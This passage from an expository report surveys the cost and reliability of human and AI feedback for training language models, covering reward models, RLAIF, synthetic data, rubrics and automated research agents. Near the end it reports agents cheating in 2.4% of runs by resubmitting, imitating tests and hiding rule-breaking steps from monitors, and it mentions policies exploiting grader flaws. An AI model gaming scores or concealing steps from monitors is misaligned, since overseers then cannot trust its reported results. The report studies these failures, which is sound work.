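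Judgements of a model's earlier outputs also become less useful as the model changes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chatbots in commercial use that developers improved in repeated rounds. On batches of comparisons collected after its training, a reward model was right 55% to 60% of the time for one type of chat data and 50% to 55% for another. A reward model's accuracy on a batch rose once the developers included that batch in its training, so at least part of the problem was that it hadn't been trained on such outputs. The later pairs may also have been harder to tell apart, since the chatbots were improving.

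Old judgements keep some value. The reward models in *CharacterFlywheel* did as well as before on early batches after learning from later ones, and the developers kept all the data. When Meta trained the part of Llama 3 that handles images, it kept only recent batches of human comparisons and dropped those whose outputs differed too much from the current model's, for example after a change of base model (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Meta used DPO, which directly adjusts the probabilities of the judged outputs, so old outputs may have been less useful than they are for training a separate reward model.

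Gao and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of what fresh judgements are worth. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on new judgements before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward is

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

The extra rounds add β × d × log k. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. If every round needs the same number of judgements, each gain of this size requires doubling the total number of judgements. The formula must fail for very large k, since it predicts unlimited improvement. Nobody in this study tested it with real repeated rounds. Fresh judgements also don't change α, so they don't remove the loss from random errors.

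This refines step 4 of the argument. Developers do have to buy judgements again, but the first few repetitions improve the model much more than later ones.

### Judging and training at the same time

If judgements go stale, updating the models continually should work best. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind by comparing four ways of collecting and using choices between two answers. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters.

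- Offline training collects every choice on the original model's answers, then trains a reward model and a policy once.
- Periodic training stops after every 25,600 choices, retrains both models and collects the next choices on the new policy's answers.
- Online training updates both models slightly after every 64 choices.
- Information-directed exploration also works online, but it selects the pair of answers to judge. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict which answer in each possible pair would win. The method picks the pair on which their predictions vary most.

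Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reward signal, which makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat whatever it has just written.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000. At 50 cents a choice, that would cut the bill from $100,000 to less than $10,000. The researchers write that earlier work on active exploration had reported two- to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts.

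A reward model simulated all of these choices, so none came from people. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google had trained it on real human feedback. It scored each answer and chose between answers with exactly the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model, which was also used to train the reward models that learned from its choices. Real evaluators are less consistent. The same simulator also graded the final policies, so the test couldn't show whether they had learned to exploit its mistakes. The tenfold gain is good evidence that the method quickly learns the preferences of one consistent judge, but weaker evidence that it would do so for a group of people.

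The best-known figure from the project is a projection. The researchers fitted this curve to each method's results:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/A)^(−B)

Here n is the number of choices, and A and B are constants they estimated from the data. They extend the curves to predict that a million choices with information-directed exploration would match a billion with offline training. They had only 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve runs to 5,000 times as many choices as there were prompts. That far out, a small error in the fitted curve could change the prediction enormously. Much of the thousandfold gain also comes from the offline curve flattening, since any method that does slightly better than a nearly flat curve will seem to save a vast number of judgements. The tenfold gain matters more in practice, because a billion choices would cost $500 million, which nobody would pay.

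Online training also has to pause while people judge each batch. At 64 choices per batch, collecting 20,000 choices takes about 313 batches. If 64 people work at once and each choice takes two minutes, the judging alone takes a little over ten hours. If each choice takes an expert half an hour, it takes more than 150 hours, and the chips may be idle for most of that time.

### Written feedback from an expert

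An expert who has spent half an hour on an answer can say much more than which of two is better. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much a developer gains by also collecting the expert's explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert, writing a detailed assessment of each output and giving it a score.

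For comparison, the researchers trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using up to about 100,000 scored outputs. This raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and by 18 points for research plans. They then measured how much of that gap cheaper methods could recover:

gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

In the cheaper methods, a copy of the weaker model graded the policy's outputs, and the researchers used the expert's feedback to improve the grader. In one method, they put a rubric based on the feedback into the grader's prompt. They trained the policy until the expert's scores began to fall, then collected new feedback and revised the rubric. In another, they trained the grader to reproduce the expert's written assessments and collected new feedback every few hundred training steps.

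| Task | How the grader learned | Gap recovered | Reduction in expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Rubric in the prompt | Up to 35% | 50 times |
| Stories | Training on less feedback | About 80% | Up to 20 times |
| Stories | Training on more feedback | 100% | 3 times |
| Research plans | Rubric in the prompt | About 35% | 30 times |
| Research plans | Training on feedback | 100% | 10 times |

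The rubric result for research plans is weaker than it looks, because grading with Haiku 4.5 recovered 39% of the gap even when expert feedback was used only to check when to stop. For stories, the same approach recovered only 8%. A rubric therefore helped only the weaker grader. Training on the feedback worked well for both.

The expert's written comments mattered. When Ye and Benton trained a story grader on the expert's scores alone, with as many samples as their largest training run, the policy overoptimised within 200 steps after every update. A grader trained with access only to the comments did about as well as one that also had the scores. A score of 60 doesn't show whether the plot or the dialogue was at fault, so the grader may learn to reward some other feature that happens to go with high scores.

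These savings are relative to having an expert score every output in training, which no developer could afford with people, so they don't show that written feedback is 3 to 50 times cheaper than ordinary comparisons. Even the smaller training run on research plans began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each update. At half an hour each and $110 an hour, the first 3,000 would cost $165,000. The researchers ran each method only once or twice, and a human expert would probably be less consistent than a model following one prompt. But if an expert has to read the whole output anyway, a few paragraphs of explanation may add little to the cost.

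### Choosing which outputs to judge

A reward model learns little from a comparison with a predictable result, so a natural rule is to have people judge pairs with nearly equal rewards. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds on this idea, treating such pairs as the most informative.

In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated several rules for choosing which items to compare. They gave 100 items hidden values and tried to recover them from noisy comparisons. Their best method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. After each round, it pairs the items whose next comparison is hardest to predict, and it stops when no informative pairs remain. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing did better only with more than 17,500.

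That is a saving of about 86%, but the task was much easier than training a reward model. The simulation contained no language model, and every item took part in many comparisons. A reward model has to score new outputs that nobody has compared with anything. Random pairs also have the advantage that a developer can prepare them all in advance, whereas each round of a tournament depends on the results of the previous one.

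A close pair can also teach the reward model nothing. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Two of the model's answers were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The result is hard to predict because evaluators would split almost evenly between these answers. The researchers' method avoids such pairs because all 100 networks predict about even chances. It instead selects pairs like "positive" and "Neutral.", where the networks' predictions differ because they haven't yet learned which answer people prefer.

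A method that chooses comparisons by their uncertainty can still choose ones that don't reduce it. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse a case with one good answer and two equally poor ones. If the method hasn't tried the good answer early, its estimate of how the poor ones compare with the good one stays uncertain, and this uncertainty makes it favour the poor ones. It then keeps comparing the poor answers with each other, which gives no information about how they compare with the good one. Li and Yan prove that one existing method has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck in this way, for a time that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. They propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online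 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead favour kinds of answers that past comparisons have covered poorly.

Results with language models are mixed. Ye and Benton tried selecting outputs on which the grader was inconsistent, or on which it disagreed most with the expert, and neither method improved the grader more than random selection did. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that choosing clips by disagreement sometimes did worse than choosing at random. Meta's developers write in *Llama 2* that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chatbot. A reward model that can rank two good summaries but misses an obviously bad one would be a poor guide for training, so a developer who selects close pairs should probably keep some random ones too.

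## Replacing human evaluators with models and automatic checks

Developers have several cheaper alternatives to human judges, and on some tasks these do as well as people or better. Step 6 of the argument, that no cheaper judge does as well as a person, therefore does not hold for every task. How much a developer can rely on one of these alternatives depends largely on how easily someone can find its mistakes.

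### Constitutional AI and AI feedback

A developer can ask a language model which of two outputs is better. Researchers call such judgements AI feedback. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this feedback to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers, in a method they named Constitutional AI. People wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a model applied them.

The method has two stages. In the first, the model answers provocative prompts, criticises each answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the resulting model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge model picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and then uses it for reinforcement learning as usual.

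For the beach post, one principle might be that a summary shouldn't belittle the post's author. If the model's summary mocked him, the model would then point out the mockery and write a kinder version. Nobody would have to read the first version, which matters a great deal for text like the passages that workers in Kenya labelled for OpenAI.

Bai and colleagues still used a lot of human work. They trained their reward model on about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness as well as about 183,000 machine comparisons of harmlessness, and people had written about 42,000 of the provocative prompts.

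Other researchers soon used AI feedback for helpfulness too. Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* trained one policy on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and another on a model's comparisons. People preferred the human-feedback policy over a model trained by imitation 73% of the time, and the AI-feedback policy over the same model 71% of the time. People who compared the two policies directly were evenly split. In a separate test of harmlessness, people judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI feedback and 76% after training on human feedback.

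This is strong evidence against step 6 for summarisation, the task on which step 3 looked most convincing. A language model's judgements of summaries can be about as useful as a crowdworker's, even if there is no formula for a good summary.

### What a fixed budget buys

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared equal numbers of human and machine judgements, whereas Banerjee and colleagues compared judgements bought with equal amounts of money. At their prices of $1.30 for a human comparison and one or two cents for a machine-made one, $100 buys 76 human comparisons, about 9,800 machine-made comparisons of helpful answers, or about 5,200 machine-made comparisons of summaries.

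This project used synthetic data, meaning data made by machines. A model with 8 billion parameters played a random character, wrote a request or a Reddit-style post, and then wrote two responses. A judge model with 32 billion parameters compared each pair 32 times in shuffled order, and the majority decided. Judging made up almost all of the cost, about $1,053 of $1,068 for the helpful answers, though each vote cost about 0.03 cents.

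The team trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on human or synthetic data, first by imitating the chosen answers and then by DPO. They tried budgets from $100 to $1,000 for both kinds of data, and $13,000 for human data. Another judge model then compared 2,048 answers from each trained model with reference answers. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

Most of the helpfulness gain from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars of spending. Spending more made little difference to Llama and Qwen, and made Olmo worse. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate had fallen from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence had risen from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that more examples from one small generator and one judge add less and less new information.

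Human data barely helped at these budgets, but it kept improving the models as spending rose. At $13,000, the best human dataset beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, though not for Olmo.

Human data never matched synthetic data for training models to summarise. Llama won 72% of the time when trained with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human comparisons. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and training it with a little human data made its summaries worse.

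| Human comparisons | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help either. The researchers split $13,000 between the two, spending 95% to 99% on human data. Synthetic data is so cheap that even at 95%, a mixture for helpfulness contains about seven synthetic examples for every human one. With Llama, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of the time on summaries, less than either source alone.

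### How far to trust the comparison

All the models in this experiment were small. A stronger generator or judge might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping, and larger trained models might respond differently to both sources.

A model also graded the results, and it may have similar preferences to the model that labelled the synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues checked the grader against two members of their team. On helpful answers, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, slightly less than they agreed with each other. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, slightly more than they did with each other. These rates are reassuring, but each is based on only 50 pairs.

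The grader's instructions for summaries give heavy weight to brevity and format and none to tone, so an accurate, concise summary could win even if it mocks the man about to go on his first date. The people who compared the original Reddit summaries followed different instructions, so the human data may have performed poorly partly because the definition of a good summary changed.

The payments on which the $1.30 price is based suggest that it may be too high for simple work. Even at 50 cents each, the 10,000 human comparisons would cost $5,000, five times the largest synthetic budget.

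Human data also varies greatly in quality. One of the human datasets used Reddit votes, assuming that comments with higher scores are more helpful. Training on it made all three models worse. Comments also get votes for being funny or being seen early, and filtering the data didn't solve the problem.

Step 6 is false for a developer with a few hundred dollars and a small model. It may still hold for a developer who can spend much more on open-ended requests, where human data was still helping. A machine comparison costs a cent partly because someone else has already paid to train the judge. That training usually includes human judgements, along with any biases in them.

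### Writing the question for a machine judge

People also have to tell the judge what to look for. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) set out to train classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in comments on German political parties' TikTok accounts. Such hostility is easy to confuse with criticism of immigration policy.

When people were asked a single broad question about each comment, their agreement was very low, with a kappa of 0.175. Agreement rose to a moderate level when the question was split into whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. GPT-5.2 was just as sensitive to the wording. It flagged 21.8% of about 26,000 comments with the two questions and 30.2% with a single broad one.

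Classifiers trained on the $28 set of GPT-5.2 labels did better than classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels that cost $316. They had over six times as many examples to learn from, but a cheaper judge is useful because it makes larger training sets affordable. They no longer did better when GPT-5.2 answered the single broad question.

Hakimi and colleagues relied on people to write the questions and to label 1,200 test comments, most of them three times. The labels showed that an open model, Qwen3.5, tended to flag too many comments about border control and competition for jobs. A developer without them could easily have missed this.

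### Labels from the model's own consistency

A developer can also try to do without an outside judge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a base model label its own training examples. Their method looks for the set of labels that makes most sense as a whole:

score = a × (sum of log p(each label | all the other labels)) − number of contradictions

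The first term is high when the model can easily predict each label from the rest, and the coefficient *a* sets its weight. Suppose the examples are four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the test. Labelling them false, true, false, true fits the ordinary idea of harmlessness. If the model gives each of these labels a probability of 0.9, the logarithms add up to about −0.4. Labelling them true, false, false, true fits no single idea. If the model then gives each label a probability of 0.4, the total is about −3.7.

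If all four claims were labelled true, the labels would also be easy to predict, so the method counts contradictions as well. It starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, so that it can recover from an early mistake.

The table compares the accuracy of Llama models after training on labels from three sources.

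| Task | Supplied labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising correct maths solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising true answers | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

For maths and truthfulness, the model's own labels worked nearly as well as the supplied labels, which were correct by design and so were the best possible supervision. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the model's own labels worked better than the supplied ones, each of which was the choice of a single crowdworker.

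Wen and colleagues then trained a full assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The base model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. A reward model trained on these labels guided reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes. On average, the assistant matched one trained on the human labels that Anthropic used in production. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better.

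The reward model for Claude 4 Opus, another production system, graded both assistants, and people did not compare them directly. That reward model presumably learned from human judgements, so the result shows that the label-free assistant did well by an approximate human standard.

The method can find only ideas that are already present and prominent in the base model. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model's labels did no better than guessing, because nothing in the phrase "better poem" points to the sun. Developers have the same problem whenever the right answer depends on a choice they have made. For example, if psychiatrists have different rules on disclaimers, a model can't determine from consistency alone which rule to follow.

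One of the paper's authors reproduced the results with separate code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Wider evidence comes from applying similar ideas to mathematics, where answers are easier to check.

### Automatic checks

A verifiable reward needs no judge once someone has written the check. A program can compare answers, run tests, or use a proof checker to confirm each step of a formal proof, and it can score a million attempts without further human judgement.

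In 2025, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use, the company added worked examples and reward models based on human preferences.

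Automatic checks suit tasks where people mainly want a correct answer. A program can confirm that a summary of the beach post has fewer than 48 tokens, but it can't tell whether the summary is kind. Most requests for prose also depend on qualities that a program can't judge, although many include a part that it can check.

People still have to supply problems whose answers are reliable and tests that cover what they want. Code that doesn't work correctly can pass incomplete tests. A solution can also reach the right number through two mistakes that cancel out, and a reward for the final answer would reinforce both mistakes.

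Process reward models score each step of a solution. They normally require an expert to find the first wrong step in each example. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used a language model's own probabilities instead. They put a plus sign after each step before a suspected error and a minus sign after the error, then measured the probability the model assigned to these marks. Scoring several solutions together made the judgements more reliable. As with the label-free method, they had to correct for a tendency to give every example the same label.

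The resulting model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding the first error than the same language model judging each solution separately. Using it as the reward to train a small mathematics model led to 4% higher accuracy than using a check of the final answer. Policies still sometimes exploited its mistakes, but less often than they exploited those of a process reward model trained on correct labels.

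This supports the claim that a model can supply useful labels for itself, but it doesn't replicate the assistant experiment. Gadetsky and colleagues used a model that had already been post-trained, and they tested it on mathematics, where models have a clear concept of correctness.

### Rubrics

A rubric extends automatic grading to tasks with no single right answer. A language model checks which of the listed criteria an output meets, and a program adds up the score:

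reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for the beach post gives 3 points for mentioning that this is the man's first ever date, 2 for mentioning his nerves, 3 for making only claims the post supports, and 4 for not mocking him. A summary that meets every criterion scores 12/12, or 1. The man's own summary leaves out "first ever" and exaggerates his fear, so it scores 6/12, or 0.50. An accurate and complete summary that mocks him scores 8/12, or 0.67.

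The mocking summary scores higher than the man's own, which the developer surely didn't want. Making kindness a condition for earning any points would fix this. Banerjee and colleagues had a similar rule for judging summaries: one longer than the post should lose, however much it covered. The example also shows that the grader can penalise mockery only if someone thinks of it first.

With rubrics, people write criteria instead of judging outputs. A rubric that takes an expert three hours to write costs $135 by the earlier estimate, which is as much as 270 simple comparisons at 50 cents each but slightly less than two comparisons by a lawyer at $70 each. If training produces 1,000 answers to the same prompt, the rubric costs 13.5 cents per answer, plus the cost of machine grading. Rubrics therefore save the most money when expert judgement is expensive and the policy will answer each prompt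 many times.

Writing the criteria can still take a lot of work. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, OpenAI had 262 doctors write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, about ten for each. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses expert-written guidance in a similar way to score long scientific answers automatically and at minimal cost. Both projects use the criteria to test models, but a developer can use the same kind of score as a reward, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) did for medicine and science.

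A policy can learn to satisfy the grader without giving the user what they wanted. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. This is one person's impression and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model, but it is the behaviour to expect from optimising against any imperfect judge.

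### AI agents that reduce measurable failures

Automatic scores also let AI systems do some of the research into training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of undesirable behaviour in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, flattery and making up facts.

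Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and then tried again. To calculate the score, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect score the method closed on each of three to five tests, then took the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 33%.

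The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvement didn't carry over when the agents optimised only one test, so a variety of tests was needed.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a team of five would cost roughly $130 for that time, excluding training. A researcher at $150 an hour would cost up to $1,200 for one idea.

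Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents could learn from each result, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. The fairer conclusion is that agents can try many more methods than people can. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

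Monitors found that agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. The agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, wrote training data that imitated the tests, or hid steps that broke the rules. The researchers excluded these runs, but a developer without monitors might have counted them as successes.

People chose the failures, selected and validated the tests, and set the rules, but they did not have to judge each of the thousands of outputs, or even each method. This greatly weakens both step 4 and step 6 for failures that people already know how to measure.

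### Judging research proposals

Models do much worse at judging research that nobody has carried out yet. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE*, also from August 2026, tests whether a model can pick which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 92 pairs of proposals.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models' results were indistinguishable from guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance.

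People found the task hard too. Ten researchers first scored the proposals alone, and those who scored the same proposals agreed on only 53% of pairs. They then discussed their disagreements in twos and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher out of five. The 77% applies to these clearer cases, so it doesn't measure people's accuracy on research proposals in general.

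Collecting the judgements took about 90 hours of the researchers' time. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, this would cost about $13,500, or nearly $150 for each pair in the finished test. The discussions were worth having, because 17% of the disagreements came from someone misreading a proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, which are harder to settle by talking.

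Written criteria did not make the models reliable judges. Under the rubric, neither the researchers nor the models were supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

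### Why measurable outcomes make the difference

The agents that reduced flattery and deception didn't need good judgement about which idea would work, because they could try 150 ideas and choose among them by score. A proposal in *TASTE* has no such score. The human proposals it was modelled on were each planned to take one or two researchers four months, so trying 150 of them one after another would take 50 years.

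Other tests show a similar gap between producing ideas and choosing among them. *rTaste* (2026) found that agents often proposed useful small experiments, but it found no evidence that their favourite was better than the first one they wrote. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them. The AI proposals came closest to published papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A judge that relies on how a proposal reads would miss much of that difference.

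Models can get better at predicting which research ideas will work when they have real outcomes to learn from. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used pairs of ideas for which experiments had already shown which one worked better. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing. A model trained on past results, with access to a search tool for papers, was right on 64.4% of 45 difficult pairs, while groups of five experts were right on 48.9%. The sample is small, but the comparison suggests that the obstacle in *TASTE* is partly a lack of outcomes to train on. Training only on researchers' preferences would teach a model to agree with researchers even when they are wrong.

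*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in research nobody can easily check, models may produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other models notice, leaving developers confident in a system that isn't safe. For example, a bad argument that a future model will be safe may get a high score, whereas testing exposes a bad method for reducing flattery within an hour.

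Developers can make more problems measurable. Chen and colleagues see this as the human role, with people building the tests and agents searching for methods that pass them. Deception became a suitable task for their agents only because people had already devised situations in which a model would state something it had reason to believe was false.
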